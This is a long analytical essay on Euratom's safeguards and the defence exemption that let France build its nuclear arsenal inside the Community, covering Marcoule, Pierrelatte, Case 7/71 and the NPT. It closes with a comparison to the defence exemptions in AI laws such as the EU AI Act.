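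France's obligation to Euratom is broader than its obligation to the IAEA and harder to leave. Calvez, Barriere and colleagues (2023), who represent the French authorities and the main nuclear companies, explain in *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France* that Euratom covers all civil material wherever it is in France. Withdrawing material from IAEA inspection would not by itself release it from Euratom. France would also have to assign the material to defence, which it could not lawfully do if a supplier had reserved it for peaceful use.

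Because the IAEA sees less in France than in neighbouring countries, the regulation requires advance notice of significant shipments between France and the other members. The sender has to notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing the material, and the recipient at least five working days before unpacking it. The threshold is one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For plutonium it equals one ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the operator multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment:

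- Uranium at 4%, typical of power-station fuel, reaches the threshold at 625 kg, because 625 × 0.04² = 1.
- Uranium at 90%, typical of weapons, reaches it at about 1.23 kg, because 1.23 × 0.9² is about 1.

Operators must also give notice of smaller shipments if a plant's total transfers to or from the same country may exceed one effective kilogram within 12 months, so they cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large delivery.

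### How much inspectors do in France

Euratom carried out 326 inspections in France in 2017, using about 1,399 person-days, according to Bonino and Oddou. Including the IAEA's work, the totals were 345 inspections and 1,521 person-days. Outside inspection in France therefore depends mostly on Euratom, since the IAEA accounted for only about 8% of the person-days.

France accounted for about 37% of inspection effort in the EU that year, when the United Kingdom was still a member. Its share was large because its nuclear industry is large. France has every stage of the nuclear fuel cycle except mining, and by 2023 it had nearly 180 accounting areas, according to Calvez and colleagues. Orano enriches uranium, reprocesses spent fuel and makes fuel containing plutonium, while Électricité de France runs the power stations. Other operators make conventional fuel, do research and manage waste.

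If the number of areas was similar in 2017, inspectors made fewer than two visits per area on average. They probably visited some areas more often than others, because a reprocessing plant with tonnes of separated plutonium needs far more attention than a store of natural uranium.

Bonino and Oddou call France the most heavily controlled nuclear-weapon state in the world. That is plausible, but the comparison favours France because most other nuclear-weapon states are outside Euratom. The ranking also measures civil inspections, and France could have twice as many of those without giving anyone access to a weapons plant.

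### What the checks have found

The inspectors' reported findings mostly concern bad bookkeeping. For example, after a stocktaking at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland in March 1991, Euratom inspectors told the operator that its accounts were deficient and that it had failed to record some transfers. In August the operator modified its uranium scrap recovery plant, but the unrecorded transfers continued. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) records that another stocktaking in November revealed an unacceptable discrepancy. The Commission issued a formal warning about a year after the inspectors first raised the problem.

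In 1994 the Commission also issued a warning to a plant at Cadarache, a nuclear research centre in southern France. A warning is the mildest sanction in Article 83 of the treaty, and the next is the withdrawal of financial or technical assistance. The case is still evidence that the Commission was willing to sanction an operator in a nuclear-weapon state that had fought hard to limit the Commission's powers.

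Euratom official W. Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, attributes Euratom's record of detecting no major diversion since 1958 to the Commission's powers, which are unusually strong for an international inspectorate. But this record does not prove that no major diversion occurred. It also does not indicate the size of the French arsenal, because France can lawfully assign free material to defence, and this does not count as diversion.

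The civil accounts can give the Commission some information about the defence side. If they show that 300 kg of plutonium has left for defence and 100 kg has come back, the civil sector has contributed a net 200 kg to the military stock. The real contribution could be larger, because material liable to be assigned to defence may never have entered the ordinary accounts. To work out the size of the military stock, the Commission would also need to know how much plutonium France had made in exempt plants, used in tests and lost as waste. France does not have to report any of those figures to Euratom.

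## How France built its arsenal inside the Community

France tested its first nuclear bomb on 13 February 1960, when Euratom was two years old. France made plutonium for weapons until 1992 and highly enriched uranium until 1996, and it belonged to the Community throughout. Since France does not have to report military production to Euratom, most of what outsiders know about that production comes from French official histories and independent estimates.

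### Plutonium from Marcoule

The same organisation ran France's civil and military nuclear programmes. In October 1945 de Gaulle's provisional government created an atomic energy commission, the CEA, to serve science, industry and national defence. In July 1952 parliament approved the CEA's first five-year plan, with a budget of 38 billion francs. The plan provided for two graphite reactors, which the CEA built at Marcoule in southern France. The official history by the commission's weapons division, CEA/DAM (2025), explains that the plan had no declared military purpose because it was too early for one. Power stations and bombs required the same first steps, so France could put off deciding whether to build a bomb. Communist deputies saw that the plan could lead to nuclear weapons and proposed a ban on making them, which the Assembly rejected by a large majority.

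In May 1955, ministers agreed to spend 20 billion francs from the defence budget on a third reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium and a nuclear-powered vessel. On the same day, a secret decree approved a 100-billion-franc plan for military applications, more than twice the budget of the 1952 plan. The foreign ministers of the six countries met at Messina about two weeks later, so France had begun funding its bomb before the Euratom negotiations started.

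The first reactor, G1, started up in 1956 and made about 10 kg of plutonium a year, enough for roughly one bomb on the IAEA's assumption of 8 kg each. G2 and G3 were much larger, at 250 MW each. In December 1954, military planners expected two reactors of this type to make 70 to 80 kg a year, enough for nine or ten bombs. G2 also supplied electricity to the grid from 1959, and G3 from 1960.

All three reactors ran on natural uranium, which France could mine at home. Skogmar notes that the United States and Britain controlled most of the uranium outside the Eastern bloc, and that the only important deposits in Western Europe were in France and Sweden. Plutonium made from French uranium in a French reactor carried no peaceful-use obligation, so the Commission had no legal ground to keep it out of a weapon.

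The extraction plant at Marcoule, UP1, began work in January 1958, the month the Euratom treaty took effect. That April, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard, who had led the French delegation in the early Euratom talks, ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready for a test in the first quarter of 1960. De Gaulle confirmed the order in July, soon after returning to power. The test used plutonium, probably mostly from G1, since G2 had only recently started. The first operational bombs, carried by Mirage IV aircraft, followed in 1964.

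France later added two reactors at Marcoule, Célestin I and II, mainly to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that modern warheads need. They started in 1967 and 1968 and ran until December 2009. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, each produced 190 MW of heat. The French entry in IPFM's *Countries* estimates that they also made 700 to 800 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. Another 340 kg came from Phénix, a prototype breeder reactor that started in 1973 and was designed to make more plutonium than it consumed. The uranium around a breeder's core can yield plutonium of very high quality.

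### Plutonium from power stations

In *Dismantling of plants for the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2010), a working paper for a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the French government described France as the only state to have closed and dismantled all its production facilities. For plutonium, the paper lists G1, G2, G3 and UP1. It leaves out the Célestins and Phénix, and also the electricity reactors that IPFM counts as a further source of plutonium. The electricity reactors were gas-cooled graphite reactors of the same general design as those at Marcoule.

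IPFM gives no figure for the power stations, but the other estimates allow a rough one. IPFM puts France's total production of weapon-grade plutonium at 7 tonnes, give or take a tonne. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes about half of the military total, or 3.5 tonnes, to G1, G2 and G3. Subtracting about 0.75 tonnes for the Célestins and 0.34 for Phénix leaves about 2.4 tonnes for the power stations. Given the uncertainty in the total, they may have supplied between just under 2 and almost 3 tonnes. The calculation combines two sources and depends on the words "about half", so it indicates only the scale. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 200 first-generation bombs.

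This is the clearest case of Community property ending up in the French arsenal. The Commission may have had stations like these in mind in 1976 when it wrote the category "liable to be assigned" into its regulation.

| Plant | Years of operation | Contribution to weapons |
|---|---|---|
| G1, G2 and G3, Marcoule | 1956–1984 | About half of the military plutonium |
| UP1, Marcoule | 1958–1997 | Separated plutonium from spent fuel |
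| Célestin I and II, Marcoule | 1967–2009 | Tritium, and 700–800 kg of plutonium |
| Phénix, Marcoule | From 1973, at significant power until the late 1990s | About 340 kg of plutonium |
| Gas-graphite power stations | Not given by IPFM | Perhaps 2–3 tonnes of plutonium |
| Pierrelatte | 1964–1996 | Highly enriched uranium |

### Enriched uranium from Pierrelatte

France could make fission bombs from plutonium alone, but highly enriched uranium was much better suited to hydrogen bombs. In November 1956 the defence ministry and the CEA agreed that the CEA would produce enriched uranium once it had mastered plutonium. At the time, the French delegation was still asking its partners for a shared enrichment plant. When they refused, France built its own at Pierrelatte in the Rhône valley. A military spending law of December 1960 provided for the start of construction.

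The plant opened in 1964, but its four sections enriched uranium in successive stages, and it could make weapons-grade uranium only once the last was working. It produced its first ingot of very highly enriched uranium in 1967. According to CEA/DAM, de Gaulle took China's use of enriched uranium in its first test, in 1964, as a sign that China might reach the hydrogen bomb before France. China did test one first, in June 1967. France followed in August 1968, eight years after its first fission test.

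A shared European plant might have delivered enriched uranium sooner, but it would not necessarily have brought the hydrogen bomb forward by the same amount. CEA/DAM describes the final obstacle to the bomb as a physics problem, which its scientists solved in 1967 or 1968. France's partners might also have restricted the plant's output to peaceful use.

France stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1992. On 22 February 1996 it announced a definitive end to all production of fissile material for weapons, and Pierrelatte made its last highly enriched uranium that June. France made these decisions itself after the Cold War. The Euratom treaty did not require them and would not prevent France from starting again.

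### The secret talks with West Germany and Italy

France was at one point open to building its arsenal with other countries. In January 1957, while the six governments were settling the last disputes over Euratom, the French and West German defence ministers, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury and Franz Josef Strauss, met in Algeria and signed a secret agreement on military co-operation. Bourgès-Maunoury had fought for the exemption, and Strauss had moved to defence from the atomic ministry. Italy joined later that year, as the lawyer Dörte Fouquet recounts in *Nuclear Policy in the EU from a Legal and Institutional Point-of-View* (2019).

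By 1958 the three countries were discussing nuclear weapons. Neither Adenauer's 1954 declaration nor the Euratom treaty prevented them from making such weapons together on French soil.

Fouquet argues that these secret agreements are why Euratom never clearly governed military material. The timing fits, because Deschamps also dates the German concession on defence inspection to January 1957. But France had been demanding freedom for its weapons programme since 1955, and West Germany had already begun to give way to get the Common Market. The agreements are therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, though they probably made the exemption easier for Strauss to accept, since his own ministry might one day benefit from it.

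In April 1958, while the talks were still in progress, Gaillard ordered a national test. De Gaulle ended the talks after he returned to power that summer. In proceedings published by CEA/DAM (2026), the historian Jenny Raflik-Grenouilleau describes the view taking hold in those years that a country cannot share the nuclear risk or the decision to use the weapon, so France needed its own technology.

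### How much material France has

IPFM estimates that France has about 6 tonnes of plutonium and 25 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in weapons or available for them. The plutonium figure is the estimated 7 tonnes produced minus about 1 tonne used in France's 210 tests, an average of just under 5 kg per test.

The margins of error are large, at 1 tonne either way for plutonium and 6 tonnes for highly enriched uranium. The United States and Britain have published official figures for their military stocks, but France has not, and IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* warns that non-governmental estimates often have "large uncertainties". If a French warhead contains about 4 kg of plutonium, as IPFM assumes, 1 tonne is enough for about 250 warheads, nearly as many as France is thought to have. Outsiders therefore cannot use the estimate to check what France says about its arsenal.

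Outsiders know much more about the civil stock, because France declares it every year. At the start of 2025 France had 99.5 tonnes of civil plutonium, nearly all of it under Euratom safeguards, according to IPFM. That is more than 16 times the estimated military stock. The civil stock had risen from 96.25 tonnes a year earlier, an increase equal to about half the estimated military stock. Most of the civil plutonium comes from ordinary power-station fuel. France also had 3.8 tonnes of civil highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor.

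### The larger arsenal announced in 2026

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. Flatoff (2026) reports in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, written for the Arms Control Association, that France would also stop publishing the size of its arsenal. Since 2008 successive presidents had set a ceiling of 300 warheads. *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the increase the first since 1992, when France began to cut its stockpile from more than 540 warheads to about 290 today.

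The defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told a newspaper that the new warheads would not require new plutonium or uranium. France had kept the material from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War, and she described this stock as fully sufficient. Her statement appears in IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new* (2026), which also estimates what 300 warheads contain. The last column below doubles that estimate:

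| | Estimated stock | In 300 warheads | In 600 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 5–7 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes | 2.4 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 19–31 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

Even at the bottom of the ranges, France could double its arsenal and have about half of its material left. The Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* suggests, however, that the end of production in 1996 limits any large-scale expansion. On IPFM's figures, that limit would apply only above roughly 1,100 warheads, about twice the Cold War peak. Expansion is more likely to be limited by how quickly France can build warheads and missiles, or how much it wants to spend.

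Euratom therefore has almost nothing to record about the increase. The plutonium and uranium left the civil sector decades ago, if they were ever in it, and France can move them from an old warhead to a new one without reporting the change. If France ran short, it could assign civil plutonium to defence, within the limits suppliers have set.

### Tritium from the Civaux power station

Tritium is the one weapon material that France expects to need more of. A small quantity in a warhead fuses during the explosion and releases extra neutrons, which make the fission more complete. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure the defence ministry issued after Macron's speech, explains that half of the tritium stock decays every 12 years. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to decay by half. Of the tritium that existed when the Célestins closed in December 2009, less than 40% will be left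 at the end of 2026.

In March 2024 the government announced that it would use a civil power station to help replace the losses. The state-owned utility Électricité de France (EDF) operates two reactors at Civaux in western France. Under the plan, EDF will place material containing lithium in their cores, where neutrons from the uranium fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium. It will then send the irradiated material to a CEA site, which will extract the tritium. The Ministère des Armées said that electricity production would not change and that the idea had been under study since the 1990s.

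EDF (2024) describes the service as a back-up to the state's existing means, and Civaux will remain under the rules for civil installations. An EDF executive said a second source would let future leaders keep their options open, according to Bloomberg's *EDF to Produce Radioactive Material for France's Nuclear Weapons*. The nuclear regulator was originally due to give its approval in September 2024, and EDF was to load the first test assemblies in 2025, according to IPFM's *France to produce tritium for nuclear weapons in EDF civilian nuclear reactors* (2024).

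It is unclear whether EDF kept to that schedule. In March 2026 Vautrin said Macron had launched a national programme to secure the supply of tritium, which France cannot recycle as it does plutonium, but she did not say how far the programme had progressed. The decision to build more warheads makes the programme more important, since each extra warhead adds to the amount of tritium France has to replace.

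France does not need the defence exemption for the tritium itself, because Euratom neither inspects nor owns it. Safeguards cover uranium, thorium and the treaty's list of special fissile materials, which includes neither tritium nor lithium. The Council can add other fissile materials to the list, but tritium is not fissile because it cannot sustain a chain reaction, so including it would probably require a treaty amendment.

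The uranium fuel in the same reactors is under safeguards and could cause a legal problem. A supplier that sells uranium for peaceful use might object if a reactor used it to make tritium for weapons, even though none of the uranium went into a weapon. The United States also makes tritium in civil power reactors, and IPFM points out that American policy restricts the uranium those reactors may use. France could avoid the problem by fuelling Civaux only with uranium that carries no peaceful-use obligation. Otherwise the outcome would depend on the wording of each supply agreement, especially whether it bans any military use of the fuel or only the military use of nuclear material made from it.

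### Whether membership helped the bomb

Euratom probably made little difference to the French weapons programme. The best evidence is that the first test fell within the period Bourgès-Maunoury had proposed to Mollet in October 1956, before the treaty existed. If membership had significantly sped up or slowed down the work, the test should have fallen outside that period.

French leaders had expected the Community to help. In March 1955 the government's defence committee concluded that France could not carry out full civil and military programmes by itself. According to Skogmar, the committee therefore asked the foreign minister to seek a European organisation for atomic energy. France's nuclear effort was then about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of America's.

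The other five members paid for some civil research, as the weapons lobby had hoped, but the joint effort was too small to matter much. Louis Armand, a senior figure at the CEA, told the National Assembly in July 1956 that the experts in Brussels expected it to cover only 20% of equipment, and that national research would stay independent. Fouquet, who quotes the speech, adds that the other members preferred American reactors to French ones, so Euratom did not bring France a large export market either. CEA/DAM puts the arsenal's cost from 1960 to 1990 at €150–160 billion, and by the end of de Gaulle's presidency in 1969 it took up half of all military investment. Any savings on civil research would have covered only a small part of that cost.

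Foreign uranium could have helped indirectly by leaving more French uranium for weapons. In the early years this effect must have been slight. The joint US-Euratom programme launched in 1958 aimed at only about six power reactors for all six countries, and Bourgès-Maunoury had told parliament that plutonium output determined the pace of weapons work. More uranium would not have helped without more reactors to irradiate it. The effect may have been larger in later decades, when France imported fuel for a much bigger civil industry, but by then it had enough capacity at home to supply the military.

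There is even less evidence that Euratom held the programme back. Its inspectors stayed out of weapons work. Suppliers imposed the peaceful-use obligations that kept imported uranium out of the bomb, and would have done so if France had been outside the Community. CEA/DAM's history does present the early Euratom project as a serious threat, which the CEA's head, Pierre Guillaumat, defeated. It claims that the project would have required a member to get its partners' agreement before starting a bomb programme. That goes further than Spaak's proposal of April 1956, and CEA/DAM has a reason to make its founders' opponents look formidable.

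The threat was still real. The failed treaty for a European army would have limited members to 500 grams of plutonium a year, and G1 alone made 20 times that amount. Monnet's purely peaceful Euratom would have been even stricter, though France would most likely have refused to ratify it.

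## What the exemption did to the Commission's authority and to equality between members

All of Euratom's members formally had the same duties towards the Commission's inspectors but, as Skogmar points out, France had in practice gained the right to look into the whole of West Germany's nuclear industry. Germany could look into only part of France's, and France decided how large that part was. The Commission carried out the inspections for both governments. It could vouch to France for all German plutonium, but it could vouch to Germany only for the French plutonium that France called civil.

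The exemption hid far more from the inspectors than it would have if a smaller nuclear country had claimed it, because France dominated the field. *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2002), a study for the European Parliament with a historical part by Mervyn O'Driscoll, puts the French share of the six governments' civil nuclear spending in 1964 at two-thirds. France also had as many nuclear scientists and technicians as the other five members together. Marcoule, probably the most important plutonium site in the Community, was the centre of the French weapons programme. Germany at first had little to inspect, because the Allied occupation had kept it out of any significant nuclear work until 1955 and it was about ten years behind.

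Some Germans had expected this. According to O'Driscoll, German critics took the French demand for strict Community ownership as confirmation that Euratom was a French means of exploiting German resources and keeping Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

### Étienne Hirsch and the inspectors at Marcoule

Louis Armand, the Euratom Commission's first president, was often ill and resigned in early 1959. His successor, Étienne Hirsch, was also French but close to Monnet. De Gaulle disliked Monnet and the idea of European bodies that could overrule governments. He objected less to the treaty itself. He had feared it would interfere with French nuclear weapons, but when he first saw the text he reportedly asked, "Is that all it is?"

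Hirsch tried to use the powers the treaty gave him, which led to three disputes with the French government:

| Subject | What Hirsch wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | To support reactors built under Euratom's agreements with the United States and Britain, in return for operating data | Hirsch overrode French objections |
| American uranium | To bring French purchases of enriched uranium under Euratom's own agreement with the United States | Hirsch failed |
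| Marcoule | To let Euratom inspectors into the plutonium plant | France declared the site military and kept them out |

The Commission had a fair case on Marcoule, because uranium in a reactor that also supplied the grid was not obviously in "special processing" for defence. But Article 84 gave Hirsch no procedure for testing the French claim. The Commission could have gone to the Court of Justice, which did not rule on military sites until 2005. The political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, quoted in the European Parliament study, concluded that France had won the argument over "where national defense purposes began". Much the same result later became law in the 1976 regulation, under which France alone assigns material to defence.

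When Hirsch's term ended, de Gaulle refused to nominate him again, although the other five governments wanted him to stay. Pierre Chatenet, whom O'Driscoll describes as more docile, took over in January 1962.

Inspection was probably not the main reason for de Gaulle's decision. France could protect Marcoule by calling it military, whoever was president of the Commission. It had no similar defence on research money, where Hirsch had used the Community's rules to overrule France in 1961 and could have done so again. O'Driscoll treats all three disputes as signs of the same problem for de Gaulle, which was that Hirsch behaved as if he headed an authority above the governments. Even so, the affair must have weakened the Commission on inspection too, since any later president could see what might happen if he pressed France too hard.

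### The supply rules and Case 7/71

France also resisted the Commission in areas the defence exemption did not cover. The founders had given the Supply Agency its monopoly on contracts because they expected uranium to be scarce, but after 1960 there was a surplus. The agency's rules of May 1960 let buyers and sellers of natural uranium negotiate directly when supply clearly exceeded demand. The parties then submitted the contract to the agency, and it took effect unless the agency objected within eight days. This procedure did not apply to enriched uranium or plutonium.

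Article 76 of the treaty also required the Council to confirm or replace the supply rules seven years after the treaty took effect. That period ended on 31 December 1964. The Commission had proposed amendments a month earlier, but the Council neither confirmed nor replaced the rules. France decided that they had lapsed and stopped applying them.

The Commission sued France in March 1971. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) lists the deals that France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, had made without the agency. The CEA had imported 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from Kahl in Germany, 116 kg of plutonium from the Italian electricity company ENEL and more plutonium from Canada, and had supplied about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to Italy. The Italian plutonium alone would have been enough for about 14 first-generation bombs. The dispute was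 about whether the supply rules were still in force, not what France meant to do with the material.

France argued that confirming the rules would have been pointless if they continued without it. It added that a state could not be at fault when the Council's inaction had left the law unclear. In any case, it said, the other members were applying the rules only as a formality. The Commission replied that the rules continued provisionally until the Council replaced them. It noted that the Council could confirm the old rules by a simple majority but needed unanimity to adopt new ones, and argued that the lower threshold made sense only if the old rules still existed.

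The Court found against France. It held that the members had created a Community of unlimited duration with real powers, and that they could take those powers back only if the treaty expressly allowed it. An uncertain legal position did not excuse France, and the Commission did not have to show that France had harmed another member. The Court also rejected the idea that a surplus of uranium had made the rules optional.

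The Commission had won on every important point, but French practice changed slowly. The European Parliament study cites an internal paper from 1993 in which the Commission complained that France was still not reporting contracts between linked companies. Nearly all French nuclear companies were linked. France also did not submit the purchases of COGEMA, its state-owned fuel company. It argued that enrichment was a form of processing, so enrichment contracts needed only notification. The Court accepted that interpretation of "processing" in 2006.

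France and the Commission reached a settlement in June 2000, more than 28 years after the judgment. Their memorandum is confidential, but a French note to the other members said that the agency signs some contracts in full and others in part, and receives only certain details of the rest. The Commission had also proposed new supply rules to the Council in 1964, 1975, 1979 and 1982, without success. The 1982 proposal would have abolished the agency's monopoly.

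The agency did use its authority in the early 1990s, when cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union reached the European market. It limited this uranium to about 25% of each power company's needs and refused on this basis to conclude a German company's contract with British Nuclear Fuels. The Court upheld the refusal in 1997 and again on appeal in 1999. The Council supported the policy, and France sympathised with it. The treaty had not changed since the 1960s, so the agency's authority seems to have depended mainly on whether the larger members wanted it to act.

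### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 threatened Euratom's inspectors more directly, because it brought in the IAEA. If the IAEA had replaced Euratom in the members without nuclear weapons, the Community would have lost its common inspectorate, and France's neighbours would have had less reason to see the arrangement as equal.

Both superpowers wanted the IAEA to take over inspections from Euratom. Mallard (2010), in *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)*, writes that the Soviet government routinely called Euratom "a military operation" that nobody could trust to inspect European plants. The Soviets had some reason for suspicion, since one Euratom member was building an arsenal with material that Euratom could not check, though the charge was unfair to the inspectors, who stayed out of military work. In February 1967 the American ambassador to NATO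 told the Europeans that Washington also wanted the IAEA to inspect the plants.

The Euratom Commission nevertheless kept its inspectors. Mallard argues that theories in which treaties reflect military power cannot explain how a weak organisation prevailed against both superpowers. His explanation starts with the existing treaties. The United States had recognised Euratom's right to inspect in the 1958 co-operation agreement, so it was not free to bargain away that right.

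The non-nuclear members could also put pressure on the superpowers by withholding ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019) reports that Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands announced when they signed the treaty that they would ratify it only after a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Without West Germany, the treaty would have been worth much less to both superpowers. Mallard's legal argument explains why the Europeans had a good claim, but the threat to withhold ratification probably did as much to make the superpowers accept it.

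The 1973 agreement let Euratom keep its own system and gave the IAEA the right to verify the results. The two inspectorates may visit a plant together, but each draws its own conclusions. The five founding members then ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1975. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to share more of the work and avoid duplication.

The non-nuclear members now had to accept two inspectorates, while France, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had to accept only Euratom. The agreement protected the Commission's authority but made the members less equal. Euratom still reduced the inequality in one respect, because it inspected civil material in France that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have left without compulsory inspection.

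### Opaque rules

Mallard divides treaties into clear, ambiguous and opaque ones. Roughly, an ambiguous rule allows several interpretations, while an opaque one conceals what the parties intended. He argues that these differences help determine which old rules survive when a new treaty covers the same ground.

Article 84 is opaque because it refers only to "defence requirements", although all the negotiators knew the issue was the French bomb. It is also ambiguous because "specially processed" has no definition. The vague wording had political advantages in 1957. Mollet could tell French deputies that their weapons were safe, while Adenauer could point to a treaty that applied the same rules to every member. A clause that named France and listed its exempt plants would have been much harder to defend in Bonn.

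When Hirsch wanted to send Commission inspectors to Marcoule, no clause defined where the military sector began. France knew what was happening inside the plant and the Commission did not, so France could much more easily impose its interpretation. A clear exemption would have been more embarrassing to sign, but it might have opened part of the site to inspection.

### Britain as a second exempt state

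France had spent two years securing the exemption, but Britain received it without having to contest it when it joined Euratom in 1973. France was no longer the only member that could use the exemption for weapons, and it now had an ally whenever the Commission tested the exemption's limits.

In 1978 Britain became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring a voluntary inspection agreement with the IAEA into force. Sudakovova notes that the agreement, to which Euratom was also a party, excluded plants only for reasons of national security. Euratom inspected all British civil plants, but its inspectors could not enter the weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield, or one of the reprocessing plants at Sellafield while it was doing military work.

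By the early 2000s Euratom was spending more than 70% of its safeguards resources on the reprocessing plants at Sellafield and at La Hague in France. The European Parliament study asks whether there was any point, comparing the inspections to searching an alcoholic's cupboards for drink when everyone knows there is some and the military cupboard is off limits. The inspections had no point as a way to stop Britain and France from making weapons, but they help to detect whether someone has stolen civil plutonium or a government has used it in breach of a supplier's conditions. Euratom's inspectors gave another reason for them, "equal pain for all". A German company would have had good grounds to object if it had to accept inspections that its French and British competitors escaped.

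Britain's departure shows some of what Euratom had been doing there. *The changing landscape of non proliferation and the EU* (2019), a report for the Swedish nuclear regulator SSM, concluded that leaving Euratom would reduce safeguards in Britain. The draft withdrawal agreement of 2018 required the British government to set up a system as effective and extensive as Euratom's. Britain needed a new computer system to track nuclear material, more inspectors at its national regulator and a new agreement with the IAEA. But the replacement was a British body, so civil plants that the IAEA did not select would no longer have an outside inspector.

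### Weaknesses that the exemption did not cause

Euratom was in serious trouble by the late 1960s. The three experts the governments consulted in 1956 had wanted 15,000 MW of nuclear power within about ten years, but the members had built only about 1,500 MW. They also could not agree on a new five-year research programme, so in 1968 Euratom had only a one-year budget, half the size of the previous year's.

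Most of this had little to do with military secrecy. Oil became cheap again after the Suez crisis, and by 1959 Western Europe had more coal than it could sell. Nuclear power stations also cost more to develop than the experts had expected. The surplus of uranium removed the main reason for a central supply agency. Before the treaty took effect, Germany and the Netherlands hurried through agreements with Britain so that those agreements would not fall under it. The exemption doesn't explain why these two countries, which had no nuclear weapons, wanted to avoid the Community's supply rules.

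National industrial policy did further damage. France, Belgium and Germany each refused to hand over a research centre to Euratom, which had to wait until late 1960 for one in Italy. German officials' rule of thumb was that Germany should do at least twice as much nuclear research at home as internationally, and by the mid-1960s the ratio was closer to four to one. In 1968 the European Commission calculated that the six countries spent almost as much public money on civil nuclear research as the United States. Yet 12 European companies were building only 16 power stations between them, while four or five American companies were building or planning 87.

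The French weapons programme and commercial rivalry caused one of these industrial disputes. France wanted Euratom to support its gas-graphite reactors, whose plutonium the military could use, while most of its partners preferred the American design. But the dispute would have arisen even if Euratom had been able to inspect Marcoule.

Community ownership was nominal because holders had an unlimited right of use, not because of the exemption. That right benefited German power companies as much as French ones. The damage that clearly came from the exemption was narrower. It allowed France to keep inspectors out of Marcoule and to decide where its civil sector ended, and it prevented the Commission from giving all members the same assurance about one another.

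### Whether Euratom kept the bomb from spreading

Euratom's defenders can point out that no non-nuclear member has built a bomb. They can argue that Euratom therefore did its most important job, and that the French exemption was an acceptable concession in return for inspecting West Germany. Skogmar comes close to this view, writing that some of the rules on ownership and supply became dead letters but that the safeguards worked. With some simplification, he describes Euratom as a temporary instrument for checking, until West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it remained without nuclear weapons.

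The safeguards could not forbid a German bomb, but they made a secret programme harder. According to the European Parliament study, a German government that wanted to make weapons from material in its civil plants would have had to declare this or risk discovery by the inspectors. Declaring it would have broken Adenauer's 1954 promise and alarmed Germany's allies.

The opposing view is that West Germany had other reasons not to build a bomb. Adenauer had made his promise before the Euratom negotiations began. The United States stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries under joint custody, which Mallard describes as an attempt to dissuade the Europeans from making their own. Later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned the German renunciation into a much broader legal obligation. The secret talks with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958 also count against Euratom, because de Gaulle ended them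 and the inspectors could not have done so.

The second view is more convincing as an explanation of why West Germany did not build a bomb. But Euratom made the country's promise more credible by providing a way to check it. Until the agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1977, Euratom ran the only international inspection system that covered all civil nuclear material in its non-nuclear member states. It is impossible to tell how much this deterred anyone, because there is no known case of Euratom stopping an attempt by one of those states to divert material to a bomb.

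## How AI laws exempt defence and national security

AI laws in Europe and the United States also make exceptions for defence and national security, but they define those exceptions differently. The EU exempts AI systems according to their purpose. The Council of Europe has one rule for national security and another for defence. California and New York exclude lawful federal activity from the risks that AI developers must assess. None of these exemptions requires anyone to report that a system has moved from civil to military use.

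### The exclusive-purpose test in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. It also places duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many products. Article 2(3), reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI systems that companies sell or agencies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors. Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security.

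In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced two paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one, but left the defence exemption unchanged.

The exemption depends heavily on the word "exclusively". The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but does not bind, covers systems with more than one use or a changed use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, add examples involving systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Together they give these results:

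| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company supplies a system only for intelligence work | No |
| A company offers one system to both police and intelligence agencies | Yes, and the company must make it comply |
| An intelligence agency uses that system to gather intelligence | Not to that use |
| An army adopts a system sold for civilian purposes | Not to the army's use |
| The police borrow a military system, even temporarily | Yes, and the police must check that it complies before using it |

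This exemption is narrower than the Euratom regulation's in one respect. France can remove plutonium from safeguards by assigning it to defence, even after it has spent years in a civil store. But a company that sells the same AI system to armies and hospitals has to meet the Act's requirements for it, whatever share of its sales is military.

The exemption also mentions only "AI systems", while the neighbouring exemptions for scientific research and for development before release mention "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, it does not release the maker of a general-purpose model from its duties, even if a defence ministry is among the customers. The strictest of these duties depend on what the model can do. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries "systemic risk", if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

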